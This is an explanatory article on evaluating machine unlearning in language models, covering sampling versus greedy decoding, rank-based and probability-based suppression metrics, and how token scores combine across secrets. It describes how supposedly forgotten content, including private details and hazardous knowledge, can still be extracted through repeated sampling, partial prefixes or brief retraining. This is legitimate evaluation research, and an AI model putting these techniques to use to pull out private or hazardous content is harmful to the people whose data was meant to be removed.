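# Testing whether unlearned content can still be sampled from a language model

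## How language models choose words, and what unlearning should change

Machine unlearning is the practice of removing chosen content from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that content might be a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers usually check the result by asking the altered model questions about the content and reading one answer to each, which the model builds by taking the most likely next word at every step. Chatbots in everyday use mostly pick each word at random instead, with likelier words picked more often. Content that has dropped from the most likely choice to the second most likely can therefore still appear, and a user who asks often enough may well see it.

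### Logits, probabilities and decoding

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them: about 32,000 in Zephyr-7B, a small open model common in unlearning experiments. From the text so far, the network computes a long list of internal numbers (its hidden state), and a final matrix converts that list into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

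p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

A toy model has a vocabulary of four cities and is given a prompt that ends "The author was born in". Its logits are 2.48 for Rome, 1.61 for Lima, 0.69 for Oslo and 0 for Cairo. Exponentiating them gives roughly 12, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The true answer is Lima, and someone has tried to make the model unlearn it.

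The city the model outputs depends on both the distribution and the decoding method, which is the rule for picking a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so this model outputs Rome every time. Plain sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so the model outputs Lima about one time in four.

Most systems adjust the distribution before they sample from it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, but the tokens stay in the same order of likelihood. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods discard the other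 tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities.

| Decoding method | Rome | Lima | Oslo | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0 |

Lima can appear in every row except the greedy one. Temperature alone never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, but top-k and top-p can. A top-p value of 0.6 or lower would leave only Rome, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. The effect of top-p also depends on the temperature, which is usually applied first. In that order, a top-p value of 0.8 keeps one city at temperature 0.5, two at temperature 1 and three at temperature 2, so the settings alone can determine whether a suppressed answer appears.

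The model appends each chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so each choice changes the distributions for the tokens that follow.

### What unlearning is for

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trace most requests for unlearning to privacy, copyright or safety. On privacy, the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of their personal data, and California has a similar law. Copyright holders have sued AI companies over the use of their texts. For safety, developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the hazardous knowledge is safer even when such a prompt works, because it has no useful information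 to reveal.

The examples that a model is meant to unlearn make up the forget set, and the examples it is meant to keep make up the retain set. The obvious way to unlearn the forget set properly is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the standard reference for success, so a well unlearned model should behave as it does. Nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model this way, and outside auditors don't have the training data.

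Benchmark designers get around this by working on a small scale. For *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) took a base model that had never seen certain news articles and trained one copy of it on the forget set and the retain set together, and another on the retain set alone. Unlearning methods are tested on the first copy, and the second serves as the retrained model.

Their results show why unlearning should aim to match the retrained model's behaviour rather than a score of zero. They gave each model the opening of a news article from the forget set and measured how far its continuation overlapped with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model that had learned the articles scored 58.4. The retrained model had never seen them, but it still scored 20.8, and it scored 33.1 on questions about their content. Ordinary English produces some overlap and some answers can be guessed,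 so a score of 0 is a sign of something other than forgetting. Two of the unlearning methods in the study scored 0 on both tests, and they also scored 0 on questions about the retain set, where the retrained model scored 55.0.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the goal of matching a retrained model from what they call heuristic unlearning, which aims for a model that declines to produce the content. Much of the work on hazardous knowledge has the second aim. The difference matters for sampling tests because a model that refuses in its most likely answer may still produce the content in a less likely one.

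### What the methods do to the forget set

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the model's loss on the forget set, which lowers the probability the model assigns to those texts. The objective has no built-in stopping point, and when used alone, the method tends to severely damage the model.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces NPO, which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and lowers their probability relative to the original model. The loss levels off once that probability has fallen far enough, so the weight updates shrink.

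Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's hidden activations rather than its output probabilities. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU as pushing the model's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, while a second loss term keeps its activations on retain-set text close to their original values. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that RMU disturbs only a few consecutive layers, so it takes little compute to run.

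Preference optimisation teaches the model a substitute answer. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that trains the model on the forget-set questions paired with "I do not know the answer", or one of about a hundred variants, and on the retain set as usual. No term in that loss acts directly on the old answer, so the old answer loses probability only as the refusal gains it.

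*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) finds the neurons that most promote a sensitive token, such as part of an email address, and edits them so that the token drops to a chosen lower place in the model's ranking of the vocabulary. It does this only for the two rarest tokens in each sensitive string, on the reasoning that nobody can reconstruct the whole string without them.

Of these five methods, only rank editing sets a target rank for the forgotten token. Ashuach and colleagues explain that moving a token out of first place is not enough, because anyone who samples repeatedly from the top of the list may still draw it. The other four methods reduce a likelihood, scramble a representation or promote an alternative, and they change the old answer's rank only as a by-product.

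### Three benchmarks and their greedy habit

Dorna and colleagues describe TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the most cited and most used benchmarks in the field.

Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to write TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent of the data).

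MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half of the benchmark and the Harry Potter books in the other. It scores an unlearned model on six criteria. Three matter to the owner of the data. The model should not reproduce the text or retain knowledge of its content, and no one should be able to tell that the model was trained on it. The other three matter to the company running the model, which needs the model to stay generally useful and unlearning to work for large forget sets and repeated requests.

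WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of several thousand expert-written multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model that has unlearned the material should score no higher than 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing. There is no retrained model to compare it with.

All three normally rely on the model's first choice. Maini and colleagues measure the word overlap between greedy answers and the true ones. On WMDP, the evaluator takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, without having the model write an answer. This is greedy decoding over four options. Evaluations on MUSE also decode greedily, according to *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures forgetting on WMDP by multiple-choice accuracy.

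An example from the MUSE news articles shows what a greedy test can miss. The question is which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, Poland, and the correct answer is 669. After unlearning with NPO, the model's greedy answer was an unrelated phrase about debris, so the unlearning seemed to have worked. Reisizadeh and colleagues then sampled 64 answers at a temperature of only 0.2, with no top-p restriction, and the most revealing one began with 669.

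Maini and colleagues had already warned of an "illusion of forgetting", in which the greedy answer becomes wrong while the probability of the old answer stays the same. For example, a token with probability 0.25 ranks first if every other token has a lower probability. If a substitute then rises to 0.60 and only the other tokens lose probability, the old token falls to second place but stays at 0.25. For this reason, TOFU also includes two scores that use probabilities directly: the probability of the true answer, and the truth ratio, which compares the probability of false answers with that of a paraphrase of the true one. The complaint about greedy decoding therefore applies to how these benchmarks score generated answers, but not to every number they report.

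### Three senses of "recoverable"

Claims that unlearned content is still "recoverable" can mean quite different things, and each calls for a different kind of access to the model.

In the weakest sense, the unlearned content appears in ordinary sampled answers, so anyone with a chat window can get it by asking the same question again. "Ordinary" excludes prompts that an attacker has optimised by computer, which may themselves contain the answers. Feng and colleagues looked at an attack that puts the same optimised 100-token string before every question and raises an unlearned model's score on the biology part of WMDP to almost 55 percent. They estimated that such a string can carry around 1,500 bits of information and that encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430, so the string could in principle supply the answers itself.

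The next sense concerns logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. If the model's weights are public or the provider returns logits with the text, someone can see the score of a token that the model never writes. Li and colleagues assume this access when they describe an attacker who receives both output tokens and logits.

In the remaining sense, the content is still stored in the weights and comes back after further training. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment on a model whose accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 64.4 percent before unlearning and 29.9 percent after RMU. Further training on five examples, all from the retain set, raised it to 62.4 percent. But further training can also raise scores on material the model never knew. When the same researchers trained Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors,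 its accuracy also rose on questions about the others. They attributed this to spurious patterns in the questions. A score that recovers after training is therefore ambiguous unless someone has run the same training on a model that never knew the material.

In practice, content can be present in one of these senses and absent in another. If the forgotten city in the toy example had been Cairo, top-k sampling with k = 2 would never produce it, but the logits would still give it a probability of 0.05. In real models, even a token pushed to the very bottom of the ranking can leave a readable trace. The RMU model had content in its weights that the usual reading of the logits misses. Before the extra training, its highest-scoring letter was right barely more often than chance. Content can also appear in samples without having been stored at all. In the bus route example, the retrained model had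 never trained on the article, but it also produced 669 at least once in its 64 answers, which is not hard to guess after reading "666".

Tests based on token ranks, sequence probabilities or repeated sampling address the first two senses, sampled answers and logits. A model could pass all of them and still relearn the material from a few examples. This is a serious limitation if the weights are public, but it matters much less if users can reach the model only through a provider that does not let them train it.

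### Teacher forcing

To find out how likely a model is to give a particular answer, there is no need to wait for the answer to turn up. An evaluator can feed the model the question together with the true answer and note, at each position, the probability that the model gives to the true next token. This is teacher forcing: the score for each token comes after the true preceding tokens, whatever the model would have written there itself. For an answer made of tokens y_1 to y_n after a prompt x, it yields the n numbers

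P(y_1 | x), P(y_2 | x, y_1), …, P(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1)).

Training works the same way, so the scores are easy to obtain. One pass through the model produces all of them, without randomness. The evaluator needs the logits and the exact wording of the answer.

Free generation can give very different results from teacher forcing on the same model. Reisizadeh and colleagues examined how one unlearned model generates a secret answer that starts with the tokens "1", "3" and "years". The model gave "1" a low probability, and greedy decoding never chose it. When sampling did produce the "1", the model gave "3" and "years" high probabilities, and the rest of the secret followed. With invented probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 for the three tokens, the greedy answer would contain none of the secret. Under teacher forcing, two of the three tokens would look almost untouched by unlearning, because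 the evaluator supplies the "1" that the model was unlikely to produce.

Several published measures use this procedure. Exact memorization, one of the metrics collected by Dorna and colleagues, is the share of positions at which the model ranks the true token as most likely, given the true tokens before it. In this example it would be two thirds, even though the model's greedy answer reveals nothing. TOFU's probability score multiplies the teacher-forced probabilities and takes the n-th root for an answer of n tokens, so that long and short answers are comparable.

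High teacher-forced scores late in an answer may thus depend on earlier words that the model would rarely sample. Teacher forcing can also make content seem less likely to be sampled than it is, because it scores only one wording. A model that has become unlikely to write "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", one of the true answers in TOFU, may still readily produce the same information in other words.

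## The rank of a suppressed token

Repeated sampling can still produce a token that is no longer the most likely one, so Ashuach and colleagues treat a token as safe only if it is outside the k most likely tokens. In the toy example, five draws with top-k sampling at k = 2 have an 82 percent chance of producing Lima at least once.

REVS, an unlearning method from Ashuach and colleagues, sets a token's rank inside single neurons. According to their code repository, it translates a neuron's value into a list of logits for the whole vocabulary, moves the sensitive token down that list, and translates the list back into a new value. The model's output depends on many neurons, so a token's rank in one neuron's list does not determine its rank in the output, which an evaluator has to measure separately.

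### The capped rank score

Let r be the token's rank, counted from 1 for the most likely token, and let k be the cut-off, the rank beyond which a token counts as out of reach. Ashuach and colleagues define the capped rank score, or Score@k, as

Score@k = r / k if r < k, and 1 otherwise.

Higher scores mean stronger suppression. The table gives the score at cut-off 100, first with the printed formula and then with the most likely token ranked 0 instead of 1.

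| Place in the list | Score@100 as printed | Score@100 counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2nd | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50th | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100th | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 101st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5,000th | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The printed formula cannot produce the score of 0.00 that Ashuach and colleagues report for unedited models, on a scale from 0 to 100. Even the most likely token gets 1/100, which would be 1.00 on that scale. The formula also gives a full score to the token ranked 100th, although top-k sampling with k = 100 can still draw it.

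Counting from 0 removes both problems, but the paper's text counts from 1. It calls the most likely token rank 1, and an appendix gives a maximum rank of 128,256, the full size of Llama 3's vocabulary (counting from 0, the last token would have rank 128,255). The code most likely counts from 0, as programmers usually do with lists. The main evidence is the zeros in the results, since the introduction to the code repository does not mention the convention.

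At a cut-off of 100 the difference is 0.01, but it grows as the cut-off shrinks. With a cut-off of 1, the printed formula gives every token a full score, including the one that greedy decoding would choose. Counting ranks from 0 gives the top-ranked token a score of 0 and every other token a score of 1, which is the same as a greedy test.

### What a full score guarantees

Under top-k sampling with k = 100, a token ranked 101st or lower has zero probability, so it can never be sampled at that position. The same holds for any smaller k and at any temperature.

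This guarantee covers one token after one specific text. An evaluator normally finds the rank by teacher forcing, which fixes the text before the token. If the user words the question differently, or the model begins its answer another way, the same token may rank much higher. The same word can also be produced with different tokens, because vocabularies often have separate entries for a word with and without a space in front, and a model can spell the word out in smaller pieces. Pushing one of these tokens out of the top 100 does not automatically push out the others.

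If the system samples from the whole vocabulary, every draw can still produce the token, and its rank only limits how probable it can be. A token at rank r has r − 1 tokens above it that are at least as likely, and all r probabilities sum to at most 1, so its probability is at most 1/r. At rank 101 the limit is 0.0099. A token with that probability gets a full score at cut-off 100, but it would appear at least once in 100 draws about 63 percent of the time.

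A token can get that close to the ceiling only if the distribution is almost flat across the first hundred places. This would be strange after "The author was born in", where a few cities are usually much more likely than the rest, but high temperatures flatten distributions, and some unlearning methods are designed to do the same. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes a group of methods that train the model towards a uniform distribution on forget-set text.

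A full score is also not always the right target if the aim is to match the retrained model. That model may still have Lima among its hundred most likely tokens simply because Lima is a large city, so an unlearned model that ranks Lima 40th could be behaving correctly.

### The same rank with very different probabilities

Suppose one model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.50, the forgotten token 0.45 and a third token the remaining 0.05. Another model gives its most likely token 0.999, the forgotten token 0.0001 and every other token less than 0.0001. The forgotten token ranks second in both models, so its Score@100 is 0.02 in both.

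If a model gives the forgotten token a probability of 0.45, ten draws will produce it at least once 99.7 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.0001, they will do so only 0.1 percent of the time. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the token in the first model and discards it in the second, even though it ranks second in both.

A token can be more likely to appear than a higher-ranked token from another distribution. Suppose a model has a flat distribution in which 149 tokens have probabilities slightly above 0.006 and the forgotten token ranks 150th with 0.006. The model gets a full score at cut-off 100, but under plain sampling its forgotten token is 60 times as likely to appear as the token that ranks second in another distribution with 0.0001. Top-k sampling with k = 100 reverses the comparison, because the 150th-ranked token can no longer appear, while the second-ranked token still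 appears about once in 10,000 draws.

A token's rank determines whether top-k sampling can produce it, but how often it appears depends on its probability. An evaluator who reports only the rank leaves out the probability, which a reader would need to estimate the chance of seeing the token after asking the same question fifty times.

### Why researchers use ranks anyway

Qiu and colleagues defend ranks by arguing that probabilities vary too much from one token to another. In the phrase "was born in Lima", almost any model will give "in" a high probability after "born", whether or not it has any information about the author. The first piece of a rare surname may have a probability of only 0.05 even when it is the most probable token. An average of such probabilities mostly reflects which words are in the answer. Both tokens rank first, however, and Qiu and colleagues argue that ranks give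 a more evenly spread score.

The survey cites the REVS paper for this, so it is not independent support for the measure that paper introduced. The survey describes a real problem, but ranks solve it by discarding information. Logarithms also reduce the spread. The natural logarithms of 0.45 and 0.0001 are about −0.8 and −9.2, which are easier to average than the raw probabilities and still far apart. If a retrained model is available, the evaluator can also compare its probability for a token with the unlearned model's, so that a word like "in" is not mistaken for a leak just because it is easy to predict.

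In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, capping the score at rank 100 gives more than 99.9 percent of ranks the same score. The capped score distinguishes rank 20 from rank 30, but not rank 200 from rank 100,000. This suits an evaluator who wants to know which tokens top-k sampling can reach, but it makes the score a poor general measure of how much the model has changed.

A better reason to use ranks is that they don't depend on the temperature. Lima's probability doubles when the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2, but Lima stays in second place. An auditor who doesn't know which temperature a provider will choose can report one rank, whereas a probability would hold only at the temperature used to compute it.

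Few works so far evaluate unlearning with a rank score. The survey lists six, including the REVS paper itself, compared with 16 that use next-token probabilities and 47 that use ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap.

### Reciprocal rank

Some rank measures, such as reciprocal rank, need no cut-off. A token's reciprocal rank is 1/r, so it is 1 for the most likely token, 0.5 for the second and 0.01 for the hundredth. A lower value means stronger suppression. According to Qiu and colleagues, the measure is common in retrieval tasks, where a system has to rank the right item near the top of a list. Researchers usually report its average over many target tokens, the mean reciprocal rank.

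Reciprocal rank and Score@100 are sensitive to different changes in rank. If unlearning moves a token from first place to second, its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5, while its Score@100 rises by only 0.01. If unlearning moves it from 50th place to 100th, its reciprocal rank falls by only 0.01, while its Score@100 rises by 0.5. A method that moves every secret from first place to second will therefore appear half successful by reciprocal rank and almost useless by Score@100.

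Reciprocal rank is convenient for sampling tests because it is an upper bound on a token's probability. A token at rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, so a reciprocal rank of 0.02 means that plain sampling will draw the token with a probability of at most 2 percent at any temperature. But the bound is often far above the actual probability. Both second-ranked tokens in the constructed models have a reciprocal rank of 0.5, which is close to the probability of the token at 0.45 but 5,000 times the probability of the token at 0.0001.

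### Comparing a token with its closest rivals

Di Gennaro and colleagues use a measure that keeps some of the information about probabilities. They object that the usual unlearning losses specify only which text should become less likely, and give no rule for deciding when a token is unlikely enough. At every position of the answer, their method, MASC (margin self-correction), compares the forgotten token with the few most likely other tokens under teacher forcing.

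In the simplest version, the measure is the forgotten token's share of the probability that it and these alternatives have between them:

share = p_target / (p_target + sum of the alternatives' probabilities).

Di Gennaro and colleagues call this the restricted probability, and they count the token as "locally suppressed" if it is at or below a chosen threshold. In the toy model, Lima's restricted probability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.60) = 0.29 when Rome is the only alternative, 0.26 when Oslo is added, and 0.25 when Cairo is added too.

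The share is never smaller than the token's real probability, because leaving tokens out of the denominator can only increase the fraction. A token that passes the test at a threshold of 0.70 therefore has a real probability of at most 0.70. Di Gennaro and colleagues used that threshold for TOFU and the news half of MUSE, and 0.50 for the books. These limits are high for a one-token secret. The researchers rely on the limits multiplying across the many tokens of a long answer, which makes an exact copy of the whole answer unlikely.

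With thresholds this high, a token can pass while still being the most likely one. Suppose the toy model should forget Rome instead of Lima. With one alternative, Rome's share is 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.70. With two alternatives, its share falls to 0.63 and it passes, although greedy decoding would still output Rome every time. This can happen even with a threshold of 0.50, because a token with a probability of 0.40 may be the most likely one and still have less probability than the next ten tokens combined.

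The next table gives the measures for Rome and the three constructed models. The last column uses the ten most likely alternatives, or all of them in the toy model.

| Forgotten token | Probability | Rank | Score@100 | Reciprocal rank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome in the toy model | 0.60 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Close second | 0.45 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Distant second | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
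| 150th in a flat distribution | 0.006 | 150 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

At a threshold of 0.70, all four tokens count as suppressed. At cut-off 100, only the last one has a full score. The share separates the two second-ranked tokens, which have identical scores on both rank measures, but it overstates the probability of the token in the flat distribution because the ten closest rivals hold only a small part of the total probability.

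MASC can be made stricter by multiplying all logits by a constant before computing the share. For the news articles, Di Gennaro and colleagues multiplied them by 5, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.2, and used only two alternatives. Small differences in probability then affect the share much more. If one alternative is much more likely than the other, the forgotten token passes only if it is at most about 18 percent more likely than the likelier one, so its probability before scaling is at most 0.54. As the multiplier grows, the test approaches the greedy test, which requires that the token be no more likely than its strongest alternative.

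The measure also determines when training stops. MASC checks between 8 and 16 examples from the forget set and ends training once the proportion of tokens above the threshold is low enough. The maximum allowed was 10 percent for the books, 47.5 percent for TOFU and 55 percent for the news articles, so more than half of the tokens in the news examples could still exceed the threshold when training ended.

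The results on TOFU show why it matters to look beyond the top-ranked token. After unlearning with MASC, the model's answers had an average word overlap of 0.37 with the true ones, slightly less than the retrained model's 0.40, so by that score it had forgotten as much as it should. But TOFU's length-adjusted probability score for the true answers was 0.33, more than twice the retrained model's 0.15. Both of MASC's averages varied considerably between training runs, but they fit the pattern of an old answer that no longer ranks first but has kept much of its probability.

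Comparing unlearning methods by MASC's share favors MASC, because MASC trains the model to lower it. Di Gennaro and colleagues tracked the share of tokens above the threshold for MASC and for GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. After the same amount of forget-set text, the share had fallen steadily for MASC and had hardly moved for GradDiff. But after much longer training, GradDiff had reduced the probability score for the true answers to 0.21, compared with 0.33 for MASC.

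### How the cut-off changes the verdict

With the same model, a token in 80th place gets a full score at cut-off 50, a score of 0.8 at cut-off 100 and a score of 0.08 at cut-off 1,000. A larger cut-off makes the test harder to pass, since the token has to fall further before it counts as out of reach.

In MASC, a larger comparison set has the opposite effect. Each added alternative increases the denominator and lowers the forgotten token's share, even if the model has not changed. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this on TOFU with 10, 100 and 1,000 alternatives. With more alternatives, training stopped earlier, after 82, 76 and 74 steps, and the forgotten tokens' logits fell less. Word overlap with the true answers rose from 0.30 to 0.51 to 0.64, while the model's general usefulness stayed almost the same. A "top 100" evaluation is therefore not always stricter than its "top 10" version.

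The choice of cut-off can also change which of two unlearning methods looks better. Suppose there are two secrets of one token each, and one method moves both tokens to 60th place while a second moves one to 20th and the other to 1,000th. At a cut-off of 50, the first method has an average score of 1 and the second 0.70. At a cut-off of 1,000, the first averages 0.06 and the second 0.51. Someone who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could therefore make either method look better. Ashuach and colleagues guard against this by also plotting their results for a range of cut-offs.

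If a provider uses top-k sampling and publishes its k, the obvious cut-off is k. A much larger cut-off would penalise the model for tokens that users can never see, and a smaller one would miss some tokens that users can see. A model with public weights has no fixed k, because each user chooses the decoding settings. The cautious choice would then be the size of the entire vocabulary, but no token could reach a full score, because ranks start at 0 and the highest is one less than the vocabulary size. For such a model, the evaluator needs the token's probability as well as its rank.

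## Combining token scores over a sequence

Most secrets are longer than one token. An email address or a phone number consists of several tokens with a rank each, so an evaluator who wants one score for the whole secret needs a rule for combining them. Ashuach and colleagues keep only the largest score:

Efficacy@k = max Score@k(t), taken over all target tokens t.

The target tokens are those the unlearning method tried to suppress, and Score@k is the capped rank score. A secret with two target tokens, ranked 3rd and 70th, has an Efficacy@100 of 0.70.

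The argument for the maximum assumes that the secret is the complete sequence, so the model reveals it only by producing every token. The hardest token to produce therefore determines how hard the secret is to extract. If the model cannot produce one of the tokens, it cannot reveal the secret, however easily it produces the others.

Under top-k sampling, the maximum token score shows whether the model can write the sequence at all. With k = 100, the model can write it only if every token is among the 100 most likely, given the tokens before it. If any token ranks 101st or lower, the whole sequence has a probability of zero and the maximum score is 1. Otherwise the maximum is below 1, unless a token ranks exactly 100th, in which case it is also 1. The mean score can't separate sequences the model can write from those it can't. For example, three tokens ranked 90th have a mean of 0.90 and the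 model can write them, while tokens ranked 1st, 1st and 150th have a mean of only 0.34 and it can't.

The answer is exact only if the evaluator scores every token. If the evaluator scores only some of them, a full score still proves that top-k sampling cannot produce the sequence, at least in that wording and tokenisation. A lower score does not prove that it can, because an unscored token may be outside the top k.

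### A nine-digit number in three tokens

Suppose a nine-digit number consists of three tokens of three digits each, and two unlearning methods have produced models A and B. In model A, the true tokens rank 1st, 1st and 150th. In model B, all three rank 41st. Model A has an Efficacy@100 of 1, and model B has only 0.41.

Model A does not seem to have forgotten the number. Greedy decoding prints the first six of its nine digits correctly, which leaves 1,000 possible values for the last three. Anyone who can check guesses, for example on a website that does not limit attempts, will need about 500 on average to find the full number.

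Model B may be far less likely than model A to write the full number. The 1/r limit on each token's probability means that, under plain sampling, three tokens at rank 41 have a joint probability of at most one in 68,921 (41 × 41 × 41). For model A, the limit is one in 150. Suppose model A gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.002, and model B gives each of its tokens 0.005. Model A then writes the full number about once in 600 draws, and model B about once in 8 million. Under top-k sampling with k = 100, model B is the more likely of the two, because it will still occasionally write the full number and model A never can.

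The table compares four ways of combining the capped rank scores.

| Rule | Model A (ranks 1, 1, 150) | Model B (ranks 41, 41, 41) | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0.41 | Can top-k sampling produce the complete sequence? |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.41 | How far have the tokens fallen on average? |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.41 | Is any part of the secret still easy to draw? |
| Product | 0.0001 | 0.07 | How low is the limit on the sequence's probability? |

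Only the maximum favours model A. It also gives the same score to sequences that differ greatly in likelihood. Ranks of 60, 1 and 1 have a maximum of 0.60, as do ranks of 60, 60 and 60, but the first sequence has a probability of at most one in 60 and the second at most one in 216,000.

The maximum also tends to rise with length, because each additional token is another chance for a high score. If unlearning has damaged a model so that every token has an independent 5 percent chance of falling outside the top 100, a three-token secret has a 14 percent chance of a full score, and a 20-token secret has a 64 percent chance.

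The minimum suits an evaluator who worries about fragments but is far too strict for ordinary text. Almost every sentence contains an easily predicted token, such as the "in" after "was born", so the minimum would be close to zero even for a retrained model.

Means have the same problem with ordinary words, though it is milder. *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of REVS, measured how well a model remembered a person's name by the mean reciprocal rank of the name's tokens. Model A scores 0.67 and model B 0.02, where lower means stronger suppression. Suppose the forgotten token is at rank 150 in a six-token sentence and the other five tokens rank first. The mean is then 0.83, although the forgotten token alone scores 0.007. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) uses a dataset with short answers partly because text length affects the mean reciprocal rank less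 there.

The product of the scores is awkward for comparing secrets of different lengths, because adding a token that ranks first multiplies the product by 0.01 even though the sequence is hardly easier to produce. Multiplying the ranks instead avoids this and gives 150 for model A and 68,921 for model B, the same numbers as in the limits on their probabilities. Multiplying the token probabilities is better still if they are available, because their product is the probability of the sequence, which shows how many tries it would take to produce it.

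None of the four rules measures how much of the secret a reader would see in an answer. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, reports both a yes-or-no leak score and the fraction of the secret's tokens that a text exposes. By that kind of fractional score, model A's greedy answer leaks two thirds of the number. The fraction treats all tokens as equally informative, so it would count a token from the domain of an email address the same as one from the part that identifies the person.

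Another option is to limit each token's score separately instead of combining the scores. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this during training to stop a model from memorising private details. It compares the model with a reference model trained on different records, and penalises every token whose log-probability exceeds the reference's by more than a threshold ε. If no token in a span of L tokens exceeds the threshold, the span's probability is at most e^(Lε) times its probability under the reference model. For three tokens and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.35. A limit on the average over the span would allow one token to become much more likely as long as the others became less likely.

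### Ranks depend on the tokens before them

Under teacher forcing, model A's second token ranks first because the evaluator has already supplied the first three digits.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured this dependence in an unlearned model that should have forgotten the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. They drew 500 answers at temperature 1 and examined the ones that leaked the price. On average, the model gave "4" a probability of 0.18 after the pound sign and "5" a probability of 0.64 after "£4". The probability reached 0.86 by the end of the price. These averages come from only two leaking answers, but they fit the "13 years" example, in which the first token of a secret was unlikely but the rest was likely once that token had been sampled.

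The maximum does not depend on where in the sequence the hardest token is. A model with ranks of 150, 1 and 1 has the same Efficacy@100 as model A, but the two leak differently. Under greedy decoding, model A prints six correct digits and then gets the last three wrong. The other model starts with the wrong digits and may print nothing useful, but anyone who already has the first three digits can get the other six from it.

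In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small character-level model on financial news plus one invented sentence containing a social security number. When they supplied the first two to four digits, the model completed the remaining ones. No one had tried to make this model unlearn the number, so the experiment doesn't test suppression. But it shows that knowing part of a secret can be enough to extract the rest, so an evaluator should also start the test partway through the secret, especially if parts of it are likely to be public.

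### Scoring only the two rarest tokens

REVS targets only the two rarest tokens of each secret, and Efficacy@k scores only those two. Ashuach and colleagues estimate rarity from token IDs, because less common tokens tend to have higher IDs.

Their example is the invented address lewis.david@email.com, which consists of the tokens "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com". They leave out the domain, and among the remaining tokens "wis" and "avid" have the highest IDs. They also leave out common pieces of web addresses, such as "https" and "www", and the dashes in social security numbers.

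Suppressing two tokens damages the model less than suppressing six, and if either of the two is outside the top 100, top-k sampling with k = 100 cannot produce the address with those tokens. But the model may reveal the address without producing every token. The example prompt, "Contact David Lewis at", includes the name, so a reader who sees only part of the address can probably work out the rest. In one of the REVS paper's samples from real text, the edited model replaced an editor's address with a different one that had the same domain and began with the same two letters. That would help anyone who knows how the company forms its addresses guess the original.

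Ashuach and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the two tokens. They used email addresses that GPT-J-6B, an older open model, had memorised. In the table, specificity is the percentage of other memorised addresses that the model still reproduces exactly after unlearning.

| Tokens chosen | Efficacy@100 (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 67.7 | 47.2 |
| First in the sequence | 86.8 | 52.8 |
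| Random | 89.0 | 60.4 |
| Rarest | 96.1 | 61.8 |

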